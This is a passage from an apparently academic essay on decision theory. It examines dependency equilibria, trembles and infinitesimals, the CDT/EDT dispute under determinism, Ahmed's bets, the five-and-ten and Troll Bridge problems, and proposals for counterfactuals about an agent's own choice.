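Spohn accepts the objection that Ann's choice can't affect Bob's, but replies that the two choices can still depend on each other if they have a common cause. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of two criminals who have committed crimes together for years. Their beliefs about each other formed over those years and still shape what each does in a separate cell.

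This explains why Ann might expect Bob's choice to match hers, but not why she should rely on the match when she considers defecting. Spohn says the players are free to break the connection, "in which case they defect". If Ann can break it while Bob still cooperates, she gets 3 instead of 2. The common cause alone gives her no reason to evaluate defection as if the connection held, so the defence has to provide another reason.

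Dependency equilibria depend heavily on the lower levels of the players' beliefs. Spohn and colleagues restate the definition with lexicographic lists and prove that any definite outcome at least as good for everyone as a dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. The main idea of the proof is to make this outcome the primary belief and the original equilibrium the secondary belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann is certain that both will cooperate, and her secondary belief is that both will defect. She cooperates because, under her secondary belief, she would get 1 if she defected. But the theory gives no reason why this should be her secondary belief.

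Reserve beliefs can support bad outcomes equally well. In the game Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Spohn and colleagues point out that one player choosing High and the other Low is a dependency equilibrium. Each believes that if they switched, the other would turn out to have switched too, so neither expects to gain by switching.

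COEDT rules out that outcome, because it requires the agents to choose well while the trembles are still present, whereas Spohn compares payoffs only in the limit. But COEDT allows an outcome that is almost as bad. Suppose the agents both choose High 1% of the time and both choose Low about 2% of the time. The rest of the time they fail to match, and each is equally likely to be the one choosing High. Either action is worth about 0.04 to each agent, so neither has a reason to change. Their beliefs are accurate and no action has probability zero, yet they almost always get nothing in a game where each could get 2.

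A game usually has very many dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes a typical game's Nash equilibria as isolated points and its dependency equilibria as lying on a surface with many dimensions.

Which outcomes count also depends on how the limit is defined. One stricter version requires unplayed actions to be worth exactly as much as played ones. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that some Nash equilibria then no longer qualify. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) gives the example of a couple who want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If they both go to the concert Ann prefers, she gets 2. She could get at most 1 by going to the other one, so her two actions can't be worth the same.

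Portakal and Windisch restore such equilibria by letting the approximating "probabilities" be negative or even complex numbers. Their wider definition also admits the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Spohn's definition excludes this outcome because the cooperator gets 0 and could be sure of at least 1 by defecting. The wider definition is convenient for the geometry, but a player can't use a belief with a negative probability to decide what to do.

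### Two limits and two choices

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with its own copy and is certain that both will cooperate. To evaluate defecting, it imagines small probabilities of the other outcomes. It could do so in two ways:

| | Mistakes happen together | Mistakes happen separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1/*n* | 1/*n*² |
| Only the agent defects | 1/*n*² | 1/*n* |
| Only the copy defects | 1/*n*² | 1/*n* |
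| Value of defecting when *n* = 100 | 1.02 | 2.98 |
| Value of defecting in the limit | 1 | 3 |
| Value of cooperating in the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Best action | cooperate | defect |

In both columns, the agent's belief that it and its copy cooperate approaches certainty, so the primary belief is the same. Only the reserve beliefs differ, and that difference is enough to reverse the agent's choice.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same kind of limit to define what its agents believe about actions they never take. It shows that mutual cooperation between twins is an equilibrium if the imagined exceptions are cases where both defect. If each agent instead believes that the others' actions do not depend on its own, the agents end up playing as in a Nash equilibrium, which here means both defect.

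A predictor creates the same problem. In the earlier game, the agent also got $100 if the predictor expected it to take the five. Suppose both the agent and the predictor are certain that the agent will take the ten. Taking the five in an imagined slip is then worth $105 if the predictor would have foreseen the slip, and $5 if not.

In the plain five-and-ten problem, the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, so every sequence of trembles that is accurate about the world program gives the ten the same value. This is why ranked beliefs and limits work there. When something else in the world is correlated with the agent's choice, taking the limit requires an assumption about how the correlation would behave in cases that never arise.

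The agent wants to know what would follow if it decided to defect, and its chances of malfunctioning are a poor guide to that. Damage to one machine would make only one copy defect, while a bug in their shared code would affect both. Soares and Fallenstein's agent that worries about cosmic rays makes the mistake of treating a decision to defect as a malfunction.

### Infinitesimals and the claim that CDT and EDT agree

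Some decision theorists think that the right use of vanishing probabilities would end the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the two theories would recommend the same actions. The argument represents the agent's choice in two stages. The agent first decides how likely it is to take each action, and a random draw then selects one. It makes four assumptions:

- **Agreement.** The causal diagram that CDT uses fits the probabilities that EDT uses.
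- **Positive probability.** Every action has some chance of being drawn.
- **Self-knowledge.** The agent knows the probabilities it has decided on.
- **Control.** Only those probabilities and the draw influence the action.

Once the agent knows the probability that it will take each action, it learns only the outcome of a random draw when it acts. The draw is connected to other things only through the action's effects, so the expected payoff given an action equals the expected payoff from causing it. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, the lesion may make the agent more inclined to smoke. But the agent already knows how likely it is to smoke, so smoking gives it no further evidence about whether it has the lesion.

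The second assumption seems to require real exploration. Infinitesimal probabilities avoid this, because an action with an infinitesimal probability still has a conditional expected payoff, although the agent will practically never take it. COEDT's existence proof gives some support to the third assumption by showing that an agent's beliefs about its own behaviour can be both accurate and well defined.

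The fourth assumption is the weakest. If two copies of a deterministic program are far apart and get the same information, their actions match perfectly, although neither causes the other. A defender can answer that CDT should count logical influence as well as physical influence. An agent would then believe it controls what its copy does, and CDT would recommend cooperating, as EDT does. But the two theories would then agree because the defender changed what counts as a cause, which is much of what the two sides disagreed about.

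Even if the argument succeeds, it does not establish which kind of draw the agent should imagine, and so which column of the table applies. Both theories recommend defecting if each copy has its own draw, and cooperating if the copies share one draw and CDT counts logical influence.

Infinitesimals don't help the agent find out either. Suppose the imagined mistakes happen together when *n* is even and separately when *n* is odd. The value of defecting then alternates between about 1 and about 3, so it has no limit. The hyperreal numbers, the usual number system with infinitesimals, can turn this sequence into a single number infinitely close to 1 or to 3. Which one depends on an ultrafilter, a rule about which sets of positions in a sequence count as decisive. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist but can't write one down. The answer therefore reflects an arbitrary feature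 of the number system.

Hájek makes the related complaint that many different assignments of infinitesimals represent the same beliefs. The surreal numbers contain even more infinitesimals, so using them adds possible assignments without giving a reason to prefer one.

### Where the ranking could come from

Experience is a more promising source. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two identical agents that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, each caring only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy, and the remaining probability to the other's strategy having been picked independently from a long list.

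Let *m* be the prior probability that a strategy from the list would have produced the moves seen so far. The agents always make the same moves as each other, and the longer this goes on, the smaller *m* becomes and the less it looks like a coincidence. They cooperate once

α > *m* / (1 + *m*)

At the start *m* is 1, so the agents would cooperate in the first round only if α were above 1/2. Suppose α is 1/4, and *m* falls to 1/2 after one round of mutual defection and to 1/4 after two. The threshold then falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and then to 1/5, which is below α, so the agents defect twice and cooperate in every later round.

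Here the agents' beliefs about defecting come from evidence that they are alike, so nobody has to choose a limit by hand. But the prior still matters, because if the list gives a lot of weight to strategies that always defect, *m* may never fall far enough to stop the same two agents from defecting forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues for a high α on grounds of simplicity, because the description of a world with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a world with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to expect copies, but it is hardly enough to fix a precise value of α, and the agents' behaviour can depend on which side of a threshold α falls.

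Without such a prior, the limits achieve little in the same framework. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that when agents are also unsure about their rewards, any combination of deterministic strategies can be an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Each agent only has to believe that every departure from its strategy would be disastrous.

The agent that takes the five can imagine taking the ten with probability 1/*n* and finding, every time, that the bill is worthless, so it values the ten at $0 for every *n* and in the limit. COEDT excludes this belief by requiring the imagined cases to be accurate about the world program, but an agent that has to learn what the world is like can't check their accuracy by imagining more trembles.

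## Which belief to give up when supposing a different choice

Trembles give an unchosen action a small probability without saying why the agent would take it. A different approach is to treat "I take the ten" as a supposition that contradicts what the agent believes, and to decide which belief has to go. Suppose an agent has worked out that it will take the five. It believes that:

1. its source code is program A
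2. program A returns "five" in this situation
3. its hardware does whatever its source code returns
4. the ten is worth $10 to whoever takes it.

The first three beliefs imply that the agent takes the five, so it can't keep all three while supposing that it takes the ten. The supposition doesn't conflict with the fourth belief, which is the one the agent needs to value the ten correctly.

| Belief given up | What the agent imagines | Main difficulty |
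|---|---|---|
| 1 | It runs a different program | Whatever produced the program must differ too |
| 2 | Program A returns "ten" | This contradicts a mathematical fact |
| 3 | Its hand takes the ten although A returns "five" | This needs a malfunction or a break in the laws of nature |

Modal agents give up the second belief, since they consult models of arithmetic in which their program returns something else. Troll Bridge shows how that can go wrong. The other two choices also have defenders. If either leads the agent to value the ten at $10, the agent takes the ten, and its prediction about program A is false.

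### An exception for one action

CDT gives up the third belief. In the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an equation determines each variable from its causes. To evaluate an action, CDT deletes the action's equation, sets the action directly, and recalculates only what the action affects. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes such changes as "principled minisurgeries" that replace the small miracles in the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. In the five-and-ten problem, CDT leaves the program and the bills as they are, sets the action to taking the ten, and calculates that the agent gets $10. This value is correct no matter how sure the agent is that it will take the five.

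The surgery also removes the link between the agent's choice and its copies' choices. Jessica Taylor notes in *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism* that CDT changes the output of the agent's own computer but not that of a physically separate computer running the same program. The agent therefore defects against its copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

A more basic objection is that if the laws of nature are deterministic, the agent could have acted differently only if a law had failed or the past had been different. The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into a series of bets. In a version from Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, an agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and never fail, and chooses between two bets:

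| | The laws hold | A law fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet *a*** | $10 | $0 |
| **Bet *b*** | $1 | $11 |

The agent should take *a*. But suppose it evaluates the bet it doesn't take by imagining that a law fails. If it takes *a*, it thinks *b* would have paid $11, and if it takes *b*, it thinks *a* would have paid nothing. Either way *b* looks better, so CDT recommends *b*, which pays $1. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent gives up $10 because of what it believes about an action it doesn't take. Here, the failure of the law that it imagines in order to consider that action also changes the action's payoff.

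Letting the past vary instead of the laws solves this problem, but the same reasoning favours *b* again if the bets are about the initial state of the universe.

A program could face a more ordinary version of the bet on the laws of physics, in which the bet is on "the processor ran the program correctly" instead of "the laws hold". If an agent is certain that its hardware works, but imagines a hardware fault whenever it imagines taking an action it rejected, it has the same bad reason to choose *b*.

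*Decision-making under determinism* traces the problem to an agent's lack of control over the distant past and the laws of nature. CDT therefore seems to require the agent to hold both fixed, but together they determine what it will do.

Elga (2021) shows in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no supposition rule avoids this. The proof covers every theory that values an option by its expected payoff under the probabilities the agent adopts when it supposes that it takes the option. This includes EDT and the main versions of CDT. To illustrate one part of the argument, suppose an agent is 90% sure that certain deterministic laws hold. Call the past "ten-producing" if, under those laws, it leads the agent to take the ten.

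- Supposing that it takes the ten, the agent is still 90% sure of the laws. Whenever they hold, the past must be ten-producing, so the probability of a ten-producing past is at least 0.9.
- Supposing that it takes the five, the agent is again 90% sure of the laws. Whenever they hold, the past can't be ten-producing, so the probability is at most 0.1.

The agent therefore can't keep its opinions about both the laws and the past. The same is true whenever it is more than 50% sure of the laws. Elga proves that an agent following a theory of this kind can't both bet on laws it believes in and always take the guaranteed bonus in a version of Newcomb's problem where the distant past replaces the predictor.

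Defenders of CDT disagree about what to give up. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* accepts CDT's advice about the past but regards the bet on the laws as a real challenge. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard theory of counterfactuals, under which deterministic laws would fail if anyone did otherwise. In a companion proposal, they have agents give no weight to outcomes that involve a broken law. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that this preserves CDT's usual advice in every version of Newcomb's problem. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats the laws as predictors of the agent's choice and rejects Elga's assumption that CDT must evaluate both problems by counterfactual supposition from the same starting beliefs.

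Gallow keeps both the laws and the past fixed by dropping a principle of counterfactual logic, which says that if *Q* would have been true and *R* would have been true, then anything that follows from *Q* and *R* together would also have been true. Without this principle, the agent can say that the laws would still have held and the past would have been the same, without concluding that it would have made the same choice. It then takes bet *a* in both cases. But the agent no longer has one consistent description of what would have happened. This does no harm when the payoff depends on a single fact, such as which bill the agent takes, but it is a serious drawback for an agent that plans by simulating a whole alternative course of events.

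### Learning the choice in advance

An agent might also know its choice because someone who can see the future has told it. In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow argues that such foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT, though many philosophers have thought that it creates a special one.

One of Gallow's examples closely resembles the five-and-ten problem. A person can take $1 or $100, and a reliable oracle says they will take the $1. According to Gallow, they should still take the $100, because the prophecy changes neither what they want nor what each option would bring. If they took the $100, they would have to conclude that the oracle was wrong or that they had misremembered the prophecy. Deliberation can therefore destroy knowledge, and someone deliberating shouldn't rely on knowledge that it would destroy. Gallow compares the person who takes the $1 to someone who stays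 in bed because they already know they will miss their meeting.

In a rival theory by Stern, the agent holds foreknowledge fixed while considering each option. Suppose the oracle says only that the person will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If they hold this fixed, taking the $1 appears to leave them $100 richer, so it looks as good as taking the $100. If the oracle instead says that they will take only the $100, considering the $1 while holding the prophecy fixed means imagining that they take only the $1 and also only the $100.

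Gallow accepts that foreknowledge can make CDT's advice depend on what the agent expects to do. In one case, a pauper going into battle can spend their savings on armour, which raises their chance of survival from 10% to 90%. The oracle says that they will survive. Keeping their savings is worth 1 to them and surviving is worth 10. If *p* is the probability they give to buying the armour, CDT values the options as follows:

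- buying: 9 + *p*
- not buying: 11 − 9*p*

Buying is better if *p* is above 1/5 and worse if it is below. A pauper who expects to buy thinks the armour will save their life, and one who doesn't thinks they will survive without it. Gallow regards this dependence on what the pauper expects to do as a flaw in CDT, but an old one. It also arises without an oracle, for example when a predictor has left a cake in whichever of two cities it expects someone to visit.

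This supports the claim that foreknowledge adds nothing new, but it only partly solves the five-and-ten problem. The person with the $100 can doubt the oracle, whereas a program that has proved what program A returns has no similar reason to doubt the proof. The program can still doubt that A is its own source code.

### Supposing different source code

Taylor develops this option in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. A robot learns that its source code is A and then chooses an action. Later it runs A and finds that A returns that action. A returns the same action in every consistent world, so the problem is to explain how the robot could have acted differently. Taylor answers that if the robot had acted differently, its source code would have been some other program, B, and it would never have seen A.

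In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that supposes it takes the ten also supposes that it isn't running algorithm A. A proof that A returns "five" then implies nothing about what the agent would get by taking the ten. This prevents spurious counterfactuals, so Taylor thinks the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

But facts about the past now vary with the choice. If the agent runs B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor expects these differences to trace back to different initial conditions, laws or random events, or to the agent being a different individual in the same world. What the agent saw before choosing also depends on its choice. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* describes this kind of reasoning as suitable for working out how the past would have had to differ for the present to be different, but an agent choosing between two bills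 wants to know what would happen next.

Ahmed's bets are a problem here too. Suppose bet *a* pays $10 if the agent's source code is A and nothing otherwise. Bet *b* pays $1 if the code is A and $11 otherwise. An agent that has seen that its code is A, but supposes different code whenever it considers the bet it won't take, always finds *b* more attractive. Taylor wants the agent to choose a complete policy as if it had not yet seen its code. This might prevent the problem, but Taylor did not specify a full decision procedure.

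In the comments on the post, Abram Demski doubts that supposing different code solves much, since the new code may conflict with what the agent knows about how its programmers worked. Another worry is that the alternative world could be very different from the actual one. Suppose the agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and has learned to take the ten. A program that took the five after that experience would probably come from an unusual world, perhaps one where the five usually brings $100. The agent might then take the five because of what it brings in that world.

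Demski gives a more specific version in which programs have a built-in exception that makes them take the five if, after at least *N* rounds, they have taken it in at most 1/*N* of them. If a tenth of the worlds that produce such programs are extremely rewarding, then by about *N* = 10 the agent can expect one of these programs to be in such a world. Whenever the agent's share of fives falls below 10%, taking the five looks like a sign that it is in that world. It may therefore never learn to take the ten more than about 90% of the time. Demski admits that this outcome is far from certain.

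Taylor replies that keeping the code fixed is even stranger. If a program takes the five, it is easier to believe that it isn't trying to maximise money than that maximising money leads to taking the five. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Demski's main objection that the payoffs in the most plausible alternative world have little bearing on the present choice.

One commenter proposes an alternative program that is identical to A except that it returns "ten" in this situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of the idea. This program gives the right value for the ten, because nothing else in the situation needs to change much. But it resembles CDT's surgery, with the exception now written into the code, and Taylor notes that a troll could punish programs with such exceptions. Taylor also concedes that the choice of alternative program is underdetermined, although in most decisions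 it doesn't matter. Taylor later became more worried about the proposal, partly because it requires a collection of deterministic universes instead of one.

### Counterfactuals without a single right answer

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski gives up the idea that there is one correct way to suppose an action, and compares counterfactuals to probabilities. Probability theory requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could similarly let agents hold many different beliefs, as long as they met certain conditions.

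The weakest condition concerns the actual world. If an agent believes that it would get $10 if it took the ten, and it takes the ten, then it must get $10. Writing C(*A* | *B*) for "if *B* were true, *A* would be true", this is

C(*A* | *B*) and *B* together imply *A*

The agent can therefore test a counterfactual belief by taking the action. But an agent also satisfies the condition if it thinks the ten would bring nothing and never takes it.

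Demski adds that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations. The payoff it expects if it were to take an action should be the payoff it expects given that it takes the action. Otherwise, the argument goes, a bookmaker could exploit the agent. In the earlier game, for example, the agent also gets a $100 bonus if a predictor expected it to take the five. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the agent thinks it is equally likely to take either bill, and a contract pays $100 if the bonus arrives. Given that the agent takes the ten, the contract is worth nothing. But a CDT agent thinks that taking the ten wouldn't affect the prediction, so its counterfactual value for the contract is $50.

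1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers the agent $1 for such a contract, with the deal void unless the agent takes the ten. The agent sells, because it expects to owe nothing if the deal goes ahead.
2. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to sell the same contract for $40 to an agent that takes the ten. The agent now uses its counterfactual value of $50, so it considers this a bargain.
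3. If the agent takes the ten, the two contracts cancel out and it has lost $39.

The bookmaker can make the loss certain by adding a bet that costs the agent $1 and pays $2 if it takes the ten. The agent considers this bet fair. It then loses $1 if it takes the five and $38 if it takes the ten.

The argument works only if the agent still gives the ten a positive probability when it chooses. A CDT agent that notices it prefers the ten whatever the predictor expected can become certain that it will take the ten, and then it won't pay $40 for the contract. The bookmaker also can't exploit beliefs about an action the agent is sure it won't take, since every deal that depends on the action is void. The betting argument therefore doesn't restrict how an agent certain to take the five values the ten. Demski reports that Sam Eisenstat, who had preferred the weaker theory, came to accept the argument.

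Demski uses the remaining freedom to avoid the Troll Bridge problem. Counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree in fact, but they need not agree within every hypothetical argument. Suppose the agent believes that crossing would bring 10, but PA proved that crossing brings −10. The conditional expectation would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge intact. PA therefore can't show that if "crossing brings −10" were provable, it would be true, so Löb's theorem no longer produces a proof of it. Without that proof, the conditional expectation is also 10, and the two expectations agree.

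A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differed. Demski replies that such a troll would punish everyone who doesn't reason like an EDT agent, and an EDT agent doesn't cross. Nobody could then cross safely, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

Finding conditions that make the expectations agree is harder. Demski considers an agent that can take one box or both. The large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and the small one always contains $1. Suppose the agent takes only the large box and gets $10. If it believes that its choice has no effect on the contents, it concludes that taking both would have brought $11, and nothing that happens can refute this. In a logical inductor, a trader that correctly bet that taking both would bring $1 appears to lose that money permanently.

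Demski therefore considers bets that the market refunds when the agent doesn't take the action. These refunds protect the correct trader, but they also protect the trader who falsely bets that the ten is worthless, so the agent still needs a reason to try the ten. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that met all these requirements.

### Forward induction applied to oneself

An agent could also give up the fourth belief, about what the bills are worth. It would do so if it treated itself as Bob treats Ann in forward induction, and strongly believed in its own rationality. Suppose it is certain that it will take the ten, and now supposes that it takes the five. A rational agent that cares only about money would do this only for a good reason, so the agent imagines one:

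| Why it would take the five | Value of the five if it takes the five | Value of the ten if it takes the ten | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten is counterfeit | $5 | $10 | ten |
| The five is a rare note worth $50 | $50 | $10 | five |
| Its hand slips | $5 | $10 | ten |

In the second row, the agent takes an ordinary five-dollar bill because it assumes that it would take the bill only if it were valuable. This repeats the error in the five-and-ten problem, since the agent's belief about the five comes only from its confidence that it won't take it. The agent can make this error without being sure of the explanation. If it assigns probability *q* to the five being the rare note and otherwise expects $5, it values the five at 5 + 45*q* dollars, which is more than $10 when *q* is above 1/9. The first row is safe only if the agent judges each bill on the supposition that it takes that bill.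 If it concludes that the ten really is counterfeit, it also takes the five.

The same reasoning could justify almost anything. For example, a careful driver on an empty road could wrongly conclude that driving into a ditch would save a child's life, because they would do it only to avoid hitting a child.

Forward induction can help Bob because Ann may know something he doesn't, such as what she expects him to do, and her move can reveal it. An agent evaluating its own options usually can't learn anything this way, because any evidence it had that the five was rare would already be among its beliefs. If it has no such evidence, the fact that it could have had some doesn't make the bill more valuable. The agent does better to imagine taking the five by mistake, which explains the action without changing its estimate of what the bills are worth.

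But treating a deviation as a mistake can discard real information when the agent's choice depends on something that the deliberating part of it can't see. Suppose an agent finds a record that an earlier version of itself took the five when offered the same two bills. The earlier version had a counterfeit detector, which the current one lacks. One ten in ten is counterfeit, and the earlier version always took the five in those cases. Otherwise it took the five by mistake 2% of the time. The probability that this ten is counterfeit is then

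0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

The ten is worth about $1.50 on average, so the agent should take the five. If it dismissed the record as a mistake, it would value the ten at $9 and take it. Dismissing the record would be right only if the earlier version had made mistakes more than a ninth of the time. The record is evidence, unlike a supposition, and the agent can learn from it as Bob learns from Ann's move.

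An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma with its copy is also misled if it imagines choosing differently through a slip that its copy doesn't make, because both run the same program and would reach the same decision.
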